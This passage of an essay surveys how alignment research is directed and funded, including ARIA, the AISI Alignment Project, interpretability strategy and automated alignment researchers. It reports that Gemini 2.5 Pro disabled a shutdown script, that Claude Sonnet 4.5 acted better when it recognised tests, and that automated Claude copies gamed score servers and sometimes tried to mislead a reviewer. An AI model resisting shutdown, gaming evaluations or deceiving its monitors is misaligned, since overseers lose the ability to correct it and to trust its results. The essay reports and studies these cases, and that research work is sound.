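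They improved the results by also rewarding the large model for confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on 22 language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. Supervising in steps, with a small model supervising a medium one, which then supervised a larger one, helped on chess puzzles but made little difference on the language tasks.

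The method did worst at predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, which was the task closest to real alignment work. Companies use such predictions to train their models. On this task, the large model usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap, which would mean getting 63 percent of answers right in the example above. Burns and colleagues call their methods proofs of concept and don't recommend that anyone rely on them.

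This proxy task is fast because researchers can try it with any two models and don't have to wait for human raters. But it is probably easier than the real problem. A large model may have difficulty imitating a small model's mistakes, whereas a future model will be good at predicting people and could simply learn to say what they would say. Large models' training data also includes many human answers to the kinds of question in the tests, but there will be no superhuman answers to train a superhuman model on.

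The researchers also had the correct answers, and used them often while developing their methods. To avoid fooling themselves, they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end. Having the answers still mattered on the language tasks, where stopping the training when the large model was most accurate raised the recovery by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Someone supervising a superhuman model wouldn't know when to stop, because they wouldn't have the correct answers to measure its accuracy.

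Later theory suggests that the method can't make up for poor supervision. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the large model's performance, which come mainly from the supervisor's accuracy and from fitting its labels too closely.

### The computing power that never arrived

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded their team of about 25 and reassigned its members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said the team never received anything close to the promised share. These people said it had an ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. They spoke anonymously and OpenAI didn't comment, but Leike had written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling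 for compute".

One source said nobody had ever defined the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year or 5 percent a year for four years, and OpenAI's growth made the difference larger than it looks. If the company set aside 5 percent of its July 2023 computing power each year while its total computing power doubled annually, the team's share would fall to about 0.6 percent by the fourth year.

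This history provides little evidence about whether a directed team can solve alignment. The team had less than a quarter of its planned time and far less than its planned resources, and Kahn describes resignations and a dispute over priorities rather than a failed experiment. The history is much better evidence about commitment. A quarterly budget is the kind of short commitment that discourages exploration in Manso's model.

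A defender of curiosity-driven research could reply that missions inside companies tend to end this way, since whoever sets the goal can also drop it. That is a good reason to be cautious about placing a long project inside a company. The vague standard of success probably made matters worse, because a team that can't show its progress is in a weak position to argue with a team that has a product to launch. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win that argument, and he had no role in directing the team after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. After the team ended, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop", and they put more emphasis on testing models under development.

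### Mathematical guarantees for AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which follows the ARPA model, gave its Safeguarded AI program £59 million. David Dalrymple, the program's first director, published the plan in early 2024. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who later became director, describes the program's two original aims. The first was to show that AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. The second was to use that result to help build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

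The work had three technical areas:

- **Scaffolding** would supply the mathematical language and software for describing a system, stating what counts as safe and checking proofs.
- **Machine learning** would train AI systems to use these tools.
- **Applications** would try the result on practical problems, such as running energy networks and clinical trials.

On an electricity grid, for example, engineers would first write a mathematical model of how power flows. They would set a limit on how much the AI could increase the risk of a blackout, compared with doing nothing. The AI would propose a schedule for the power stations, together with a proof that the schedule stayed within the limit. The gatekeeper would reject any schedule without a valid proof. The engineers therefore wouldn't need to trust the AI, but they would still need to trust their model, because a proof based on an inaccurate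 model wouldn't guarantee that the real grid stayed within the limit.

### Stopping before the money was spent

For the machine-learning area, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organization. It first funded up to five teams to write full proposals over three and a half months. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues, shortly before applications closed, that the program would probably choose none of the applicants. Every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and general-purpose models now seemed likely to gain most of the needed skills without ARIA's help. ARIA's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and ARIA moved the money to the scaffolding.

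ARIA then announced on the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it would drop the planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and concentrate on cybersecurity. Projects already under way would continue, including one whose team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate.

One reason Dalrymple gave for choosing cybersecurity was faster feedback. Researchers can attack software the day it is finished, while a power company might take years to let an AI run its grid. The subject is also more mature. An earlier DARPA program used mathematically verified software in real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. But the effort of writing proofs rose steeply with the size of the software, and ARIA hopes that AI can now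 do most of that work. According to the latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, teams build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, and a separate team tries to break it.

Cancelling the machine-learning area looks like a good decision. ARIA hadn't yet awarded the £18 million, about 30 percent of the budget, and anyone could check the reason for stopping against published measurements of AI progress. An organization that had already won the money would have had a strong incentive to keep training its own models. The area's failure also did little damage to the rest of the program, because the scaffolding is useful whoever supplies the AI. In the cancer virus program, by contrast, nearly every contract depended on a single assumption.

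The original plan for the gatekeeper relied on companies or governments being willing to keep high-risk AI out of general use. ARIA accepts that events have proved this assumption wrong. By May 2026 Ammann thought international agreement on a gatekeeper was less likely to come in time, so the program now aims to make society more resilient instead. The obstacle was political and commercial, so better mathematics could hardly have saved the original plan.

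The new goal is easier to measure than the old one but further from alignment. A verified firewall would protect a water company from attackers, including AI ones, without making any AI system pursue what people intend. Ammann lists it as an open question whether alignment methods will keep working as AI becomes more capable, because the answer affects how much the program can get from the AI it uses. So the program could meet its targets by the end of 2027, when it is due to finish, without answering that question.

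### An open competition with a published agenda

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, left many more choices to applicants. Its Alignment Project set two broad aims: to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists suggested problems by discipline, from the most theoretical to the most experimental, and invites proposals that aren't on the list. This approach is closer to the US Department of Energy's broad topics than to the Air Force's product descriptions.

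The project started in July 2025 with £15 million, a substantial sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. In February 2026 new partners raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101, and AISI funded 60 with grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

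The winners take quite different approaches. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's non-profit is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives shape an AI system's behavior. Two Stanford researchers are testing whether a different training procedure makes the outcome easier to predict. Projects this varied are less likely to all fail than 60 versions of one idea.

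But some of the variety may come from scientists presenting their existing interests as alignment research, as we would expect from Myers's work on NIH calls. One of the Stanford researchers had already helped develop the training procedure. Funding such work could still be a cheap way to get an outside idea tested on alignment. AISI could learn something about the value of its grants by following the 41 shortlisted proposals it turned down, although with so few, only a very large difference would show up.

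### A result from 2026

One of the early results is a test of a popular method called alignment midtraining. AI companies train a model on a huge amount of general text, and later on examples of good behavior. The examples can't cover every situation, so some researchers add a stage in between, in which the model reads many documents about the principles it should follow. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which the Alignment Project supported, examined how well this works.

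Researchers had models choose ships and crews for an imaginary trading business. A model could follow a charter of seven rules or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about following the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, so the examples alone couldn't show which motive was right. In tests where the motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

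The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the right answer was the cheapest crew. The model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time after this change. When asked about the charter, though, its answers still described the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before.

In another test, every example favored the charter, but the examples covered only five of its seven rules. The model followed the other two rules 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that hadn't read about the charter, so the documents helped, but not reliably. Baines and colleagues point out that AI companies may use better versions of the method, and an imaginary shipping business is very different from a superhuman AI. They still show clearly that a model's answers about its principles can fail to reveal a large change in its behavior,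 which matters to anyone using such answers to measure progress.

AISI had planned a second round of grants for the summer of 2026, but by August AISI's *The Alignment Project* described another such program that year as unlikely. By then, several members of the AISI team that ran the project had left to start a non-profit with researchers from Timaeus, a small alignment organization. Clark (2026) reported in June, in *Import AI 461*, that they were starting it because "alignment is not on track". They first called it Sequent, then renamed it Resolution. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and is investing heavily in automating research.

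Resolution's money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and how much computing power the work needs. The grant is several times the size of the whole Alignment Project. It is also meant to cover the possibility that the research finds obstacles showing why alignment is hard. The team can therefore report such obstacles without having failed, which puts it in a better position to explore than a team that has promised a solution by 2027.

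### The case for an alignment Manhattan Project

Some people think programs like these are far too small. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay that predates the Superalignment team, says that only about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees worked on its alignment team, and that hardly any research came with a plan for solving the problem within five years. OpenAI argued that a "focused, concerted effort" could succeed because early ideas looked promising, measures of progress were improving and researchers could study many of the problems in existing models.

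*Manhattan project for aligned AI* (van Merwijk, 2022) sketches what the largest version might look like. Dozens of the best AI scientists would join a project with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, once they and the relevant decision-makers agreed that someone would soon build dangerous AI without the project. Van Merwijk doesn't argue that this is likely or desirable, and doubts that it would have worked in 2022, because too few top scientists agreed on what the problem was and nobody had a good enough plan to give them. Forty top scientists with plenty of money would probably not have solved the problem in a few years.

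A commenter on the post compared this with the physics of 1942, saying that the bomb project had two main unknowns, the critical mass of uranium-235 and the rate at which factories could separate it. Dividing the first by the second would show how long a bomb would take. This leaves out the trouble with plutonium, but the contrast with alignment is real. Van Merwijk concludes that researchers should first clarify the danger and narrow down the possible approaches, so that a large project would have something to scale up. Conant took a similar view of basic research and wartime.

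### Friederich and Dung's objections

In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), Friederich and Dung object to the way people talk about "solving" alignment at all. They identify five assumptions behind such talk, each of which may be false:

- **Alignment is binary.** A system is either aligned or it isn't.
- **Alignment is a natural kind.** It is a category that exists in the world, like gold, and not one that people have drawn up for their own purposes.
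- **The problem is mainly scientific and technical.**
- **A solution is realistically achievable.**
- **Researchers can clearly operationalize it,** meaning that they can turn it into something they can test.

The first and last assumptions matter most for organizing research, and both look doubtful. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines a solution partly by whether people can get "some significant portion" of the benefits of superintelligence from such systems. Two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a portion was significant. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that every alignment technique fails under some conditions, which is why many researchers now want to combine several. As with parallel research projects, combining techniques helps much less if they all fail together. On this view, alignment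 research aims to reduce a risk, and no single discovery would complete the work.

The third assumption is also weak. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung argues that value judgments strongly influence the field and that researchers handle them badly. Safeguarded AI requires such judgments, because someone has to decide how large a risk of a blackout is acceptable before a computer can prove anything about that risk.

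Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further and argues that a society of people and AI systems could do great harm even if every system in it were aligned. This may well be true, but it is a reason to work on other problems as well as alignment. Public health work is never finished either, and the polio foundation still made a lot of progress by focusing on one disease. A funder who accepts all five of Friederich and Dung's objections can't promise to finish alignment by a certain date, but can still run a directed program to, say, halve the rate at which AI agents exceed their instructions.

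Friederich and Dung also warn that the Manhattan Project framing may encourage people to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible. If the public believes a team will solve the problem in four years, it has less reason to ask companies to slow down in the meantime. The framing could also slow development and deployment, since van Merwijk's project starts only after scientists agree that AI could be catastrophic. And a company that treats alignment as a matter of degree can always say its latest model is aligned enough to release.

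Even people who favor a larger effort can't say how large it should be. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 post, places alignment somewhere between the steam engine and the Apollo program in person-years of work. The post's guess that researchers are 10 to 20 percent of the way there would mean that four to nine times as much work remains as they have already done.

Others think most of the work is already done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. In January 2026, while still running Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research made no further progress. Physicists in 1941 also disagreed widely about how much uranium a bomb would need,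 but they agreed on what to measure.

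## Interpretability research and the problem of verifying progress

Alignment researchers can't agree on what to measure, partly because they can't tell a model's aims from its behavior. Interpretability researchers try to get around this by studying what happens inside the model. They can read every number in a neural network, but they don't know what most of the numbers mean. The most ambitious researchers want to reverse-engineer whole networks, as an engineer might take apart an unfamiliar machine to learn how it works.

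In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up this goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team now works on narrower safety problems and measures progress with proxy tasks. In a talk that week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team leader Neel Nanda said that a few case studies had strongly influenced his view of how to work.

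### Why the team changed course

The team was disappointed by how little progress anyone had made toward full reverse-engineering. One obstacle is self-repair. When researchers switch off part of a network to see what it does, other parts often compensate, so an important part can look unimportant. Newer models also work on a task for a long time, use tools and choose their words partly at random, which leaves much more to explain. The team thinks networks combine some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behavior, with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Researchers had learned a fair amount about the structure but very little about the rules of thumb.

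Models had become more interesting to study by 2025, because some of them deceived users, cheated on tasks or recognized when they were being tested. Until then, researchers had mostly discussed these behaviors in theory. Google DeepMind thinks some researchers should keep reverse-engineering models, but as one approach among several.

### What sparse autoencoders were supposed to do

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, called activations. One number rarely stands for one concept, because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the list using a large dictionary of "features". Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognize, such as legal language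 or the name of a city.

In a common version, if x is the list of activations, the autoencoder calculates

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

Here f contains one number for each feature, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild x from the features. Researchers adjust the weights W and b to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term penalizes an inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes heavy use of the features, so that only a few are active at a time, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse". The number λ sets the balance between the two.

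Researchers can score an autoencoder by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Suppose the model's average prediction error is normally 2, rises to 10 when they delete the activations, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction. The autoencoder has then recovered 7.6 of the 8 points, or 95 percent. Researchers found designs that improved such scores, but nobody knew what going from 95 to 97 percent would let anyone do. The missing few percent might also contain what a safety researcher was looking for. Larger autoencoders did pick up concepts that smaller ones had missed.

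Google DeepMind thinks its work went slowly because it pursued these scores instead of trying the autoencoders on tasks. Japan's Fifth Generation project had a similar problem with inferences per second. The DeepMind team learned more from tasks. It had expected a classifier built from sparse features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but it mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget things. They were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model has any information about a person or place. The team therefore gave autoencoders a lower priority but didn't drop them completely.

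### Rules for focused and curiosity-driven projects

The team now divides its work into two kinds of project. A focused project begins with an account of how the research could help AI turn out well. The researchers then choose an intermediate goal, which they call a North Star, and after that a proxy task they can try on current models. For example, if the goal is to identify hidden aims in future AI systems, the proxy task might be to train a model to have a secret aim and ask researchers who haven't been told the aim to find it.

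By the team's standard, a proxy task is good enough if success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the goal. They also have to keep looking for ways the task could mislead them. For example, a lie detector that only catches models thinking "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test made up of such cases but miss every more careful lie.

In a curiosity-driven project, researchers follow whatever looks interesting, but they start with a kind of model or behavior that is likely to matter for safety. Every few days they review what they have found. After about two weeks they look for a way to test their ideas, using either a task or a prediction that could turn out wrong. If they can't find one, they should normally drop the project, though they can extend it once for a fixed time.

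Two researchers supervised by the team, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, began a project of this kind by comparing a model trained to reason step by step with the model it was built from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. Venhoff and Arcuschin guessed that the original model could already reconsider but didn't do so at the right times. They generated answers with the original model and used the reasoning model mostly to determine when it should go back. This combination recovered much of the reasoning model's performance, which was good evidence for their guess.

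The team also tries the simplest methods first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and traced the behavior to confusion over conflicting instructions to finish its task and to allow the shutdown. Once they specified that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals.

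In Manso's model, short contracts discourage exploration, but a time limit on a project need not if researchers who drop one idea can try another. A more serious drawback of a two-week limit is that it favors ideas that show promise quickly. The Google DeepMind team concedes that undirected work may produce more of the biggest discoveries, and some of its members want more of that work. But the team argues that most interpretability researchers already prefer undirected work, so the next researcher to enter the field would probably do more good with a proxy task.

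Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic leaves more room for curiosity-driven research. Lindsey finds tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful along the way. One project Lindsey supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and had no clear goal for a month or two. The researchers then found a pattern of activity that seemed to track how strongly a model was playing the role of a helpful assistant, and tested whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind attributes the team's success partly to good judgment and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

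### Ngo's objection and two replies

In the comments on the DeepMind post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that this kind of planning steers people away from important discoveries, because it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the greatest breakthroughs will matter. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

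Like Polanyi's story about relativity, this argument relies on famous successes. It gives some researchers a good reason to work without a plan for impact, but it can't show how many should. Newton and Darwin also had no deadline. The DeepMind team thinks there is a real chance that AI will match people at most intellectual work within two to five years. If that happens, a discovery that takes twenty years would come too late to help.

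Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AI safety, replied that "the vast, vast majority of progress in the world" comes from incremental approaches. The histories of penicillin fermentation and speech recognition support this. But both fields had a reliable measure of progress, so researchers could tell which small changes were improvements and build on them. Incremental work is much less useful when nobody can tell whether a change is an improvement.

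Ngo then narrowed the objection. He wanted more scientific work on alignment and less engineering, and he thinks one sign of scientific work is that people will know beforehand whether it has succeeded. Shah thinks methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be sure of this in advance. So they disagree less about curiosity than about the value of a safety method that users can't verify before they need it.

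Another commenter, probably Wei Dai, pointed out that Ngo's advice could be dangerous, because curiosity drove much of the progress in AI and so helped create the risks that alignment researchers now worry about. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, while deep learning advanced because researchers put this aside in favor of higher scores. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct afterward. The history supports both of them. The CIFAR program that kept neural network research going did set out to learn how the brain learns, but contests and commercial money then turned its methods into much more powerful systems.

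Choosing projects for their impact on safety doesn't remove the danger of speeding up AI either. According to *What just happened?*, an essay probably also by Ngo, OpenAI researchers justified WebGPT, a model that could search the internet, partly by arguing that looking things up would make it more honest. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, according to the essay, and ChatGPT's launch drew billions of dollars into AI. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several interpretability findings that also led to better models, including the discovery of induction heads, parts of a network that help it continue a repeated pattern. Funders who want to avoid speeding up AI therefore have to consider what people could do with a result, whatever its discoverers intended.

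### The case for full understanding

A few days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published a personal defense of the ambitious approach, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares the approach to using a debugger, a tool that lets programmers watch a program's inner state as it runs. Without one, they print a few values and guess the rest, which can take many experiments and still mislead them. A debugger often shows at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that future AI will be very different from current models, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to predict when it will stop working.

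Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that a healthy field needs good feedback, but thinks ambitious interpretability already has it. In one kind of test, researchers identify a circuit, the small part of a network that they believe produces a behavior. They replace everything outside it with average values and check whether the behavior survives. If it doesn't, they have missed something. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests, so there is plenty of room to improve.

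The circuits that researchers use to explain model behavior have become much simpler. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500. Gao's group has since explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the group trained new models designed to be easy to interpret, and its method can't handle the largest models. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model, from 2018.

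One critical reply calls full understanding unattainable because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up details as needed wouldn't solve this, since a hidden structure elsewhere in the model could make any answer wrong. A more supportive reply points out that if developers use simple interpretability tools to correct a model, they may train it to have thoughts those tools can't detect, and that deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

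The two approaches could continue side by side, but judging both by the same score may favor one of them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that research judged by its results on tasks will drive out research that produces understanding. Interpretability methods take more resources than asking a model questions, yet reviewers compare the two by the same score. The worry is fair, and the history of AI contests suggests this can happen to a whole field. But the autoencoder scores were meant to track understanding, and the researchers who improved them still learned little. Gao's circuit tests seem better because they can show that a particular explanation is wrong.

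### A test that the model recognized

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to zero. According to Google DeepMind's account, the model had become much better at recognizing tests, and when it recognized one, it deliberately chose the most ethical action. Lindsey's team wanted to know how the model would behave if it didn't suspect it was being tested.

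The team used a steering vector. To make one, researchers give a model two prompts that differ mainly in one respect, such as whether the situation sounds like a test, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference approximates how the model represents "this is a test", and researchers can suppress that representation by subtracting the vector from the activations while the model works. With it suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and the field's large investment in sparse autoencoders hadn't produced anything better for this purpose.

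The 8 percent isn't the model's true rate of misbehavior either. Subtracting the vector might have caused some of the misbehavior, if the vector also contained something related to good conduct. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but recommends checking for it. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it behave any worse, so the figure depends on which vector researchers choose. The experiment does show that the original rate of zero didn't prove the model was aligned.

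DeepMind's post uses this project as its leading example of pragmatic research. The project addressed a specific safety problem, but it began when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was talking to real users, and that question led to the method.

Tests become less informative the more often a model recognizes them. Suppose researchers run 1,000 tests and the model suspects it is being tested in 95 percent of them. It may still behave normally in many of those, but only about 50 tests are left for comparison. If the model misbehaves 1 percent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, researchers should expect to see less than one instance in those 50. The organizers of the protein contest didn't have this problem, because a protein's shape doesn't depend on who is testing it.

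### Automated researchers on a scored problem

AI systems now do some alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy could run its own experiments and share results and code with the others. They worked on weak-to-strong generalization, trying to recover as much as possible of the performance gap between a small supervising model and its larger student.

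The main task was predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task on which OpenAI's Superalignment team had done worst. In the technical report *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that two of them first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23 percent of the gap. The copies of Claude recovered 97 percent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

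The copies also found ways to cheat that none of the human researchers had predicted. In math, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. In coding, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The server that scored their predictions allowed unlimited attempts, so they could find the right answer to a question by submitting two sets of answers that differed only on that question and seeing which scored higher. Other copies trained the same method many times and kept the luckiest result.

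Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found and checked whether the best methods worked elsewhere. The top method recovered 94 percent of the gap in math and 47 percent in coding, where it still did about twice as well as the human-tuned methods. The second-best recovered 75 percent in math but made coding worse. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, one of the methods gave a half-point improvement, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it recovered 78 percent of the gap in the original task, well below the record. So the researchers still don't know whether the best method would work on a production model.

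The experiment also compared ways of organizing research, and the AI researchers did best when they were assigned directions but left free to choose their methods. Copies that chose their own starting points soon settled on similar ideas. The team whose members each received a different but vague direction, such as using interpretability tools, improved faster and did better in the end. This comparison involved only one team of nine under each arrangement. In smaller trials, making the copies follow a fixed sequence of steps hurt their work. Nobody can run such comparisons properly on human researchers, because people who tried the same problem twice would remember their first attempt.

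### A second experiment with better safeguards

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tried a similar approach on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and leaking private information. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure, and each training method had about 30 minutes on one chip. To make cheating harder, Chen and colleagues scored every method on three to five tests together, hid another test completely and had a separate copy of Claude inspect the code.

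The best methods closed between 26 percent (sycophancy) and 96 percent (reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a score) of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the hidden test score. The selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the AI researchers optimized only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so it was important to use several.

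Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods all really closed 40 percent of the gap, and random error typically shifted each score by 5 points, the highest score would be around 53 percent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the comparison as a fair contest.

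They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the model resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. The true rate could be higher, since the monitors were also AI systems and may have missed some cases. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed the suspicious cases, so it may have the same blind spots in both roles.

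Human direction didn't help this time. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the AI chose its own idea, and giving five copies different human ideas made no difference either. The two experiments used different models and problems. In the August experiment, all the copies also started with a shared survey of earlier research, which may have made human direction less necessary.

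In a last trial, which was closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on that audit, while Anthropic had not trained the released model specifically to pass it. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

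### Research that experiments can't check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, they ask whether a score improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes correct new predictions. Conceptual research offers neither check, so people have to evaluate it mainly by thinking and arguing, as in philosophy, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement that way.

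Both Anthropic experiments belong to the first kind. Much interpretability research is normal science, including the study of when reasoning models reconsider. Nobody has a superhuman model to test supervision on, so it is largely a conceptual question whether success at supervising a small model is good evidence about supervising a superhuman one.

Carlsmith hopes that AI can first do a huge amount of the alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Some of that research would improve the methods for supervising AI, making it safer to then automate the conceptual part. Anthropic chose its first task for a similar reason. If AI researchers found a form of weak-to-strong supervision that worked on many subjects, people could use it to train the AI researchers to judge research that has no score.

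This plan could fail even if the AI systems are honest. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many alignment tasks have no clear criteria, and that human judgment on them is systematically flawed. AI agents could therefore produce a convincing safety assessment full of errors that nobody catches. Carlsmith warns that systems with aims of their own might also sabotage their research or withhold their best ideas. Better experiments would help with both problems, but someone would still have to judge whether the experiments covered the dangerous cases.

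In the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a reader objected that normal science needs conceptual work too. The reader had found very different figures for how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemical signals, and could not tell from the figures alone what each experiment had measured. The history of Sonnet 4.5 supports this objection. Its misalignment score had reached the best possible value, and people had to doubt the test before they could design an experiment to check it. An automated researcher rewarded for lowering that score would have had no reason to question the test.

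### Where alignment has theory, measures and feedback

The three conditions that mattered in earlier programs apply very unevenly to alignment. The table compares several parts of the field.

| Part of alignment | Mature theory? | Sound measure? | Fast feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing known failures, such as sycophancy | No, but many methods to try | Fairly good for small models, doubtful for models that recognize tests | Yes, within hours |
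| Supervising a stronger model | Only partial | Yes, while researchers have the right answers | Yes, within hours or days |
| Finding an aim that researchers planted | No | Yes, because they know the answer | Yes |
| Explaining a small network completely | Only partial | Partly, through circuit tests | Yes |
| Finding an aim that nobody planted | No | No | Only on proxy tasks |
| Judging whether a superhuman system is safe | No | No | No |

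No part of the field has a mature theory, but in the areas listed in the first four rows, researchers can measure progress well enough to learn from their mistakes. The polio foundation also started without much of the theory it needed, and its researchers made progress by answering one testable question after another. However, they could test their answers on the disease itself, whereas alignment researchers mostly work on stand-ins for the problem they want to solve.

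When researchers plant a hidden aim in a model, they can score a search for it because they know what it is. But investigators may also be able to find, in the training data, the documents used to plant it. Google DeepMind notes that some successful searches in one such exercise were essentially a clever text search through that data. If a model developed an aim by itself, there would be no such documents to find. If a search for such an aim found nothing, the model might have no hidden aim, or the method might have missed it.

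Reading the model's activations may not remove that doubt. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that neither interpretability nor behavioral tests will make safeguards for superintelligence highly reliable without major breakthroughs, because it is hard to be very confident about any complex property of a complex system. Interpretability could still help with the less powerful systems that come first. Researchers can study those systems directly, and may be able to correct a mistake before the next system arrives.
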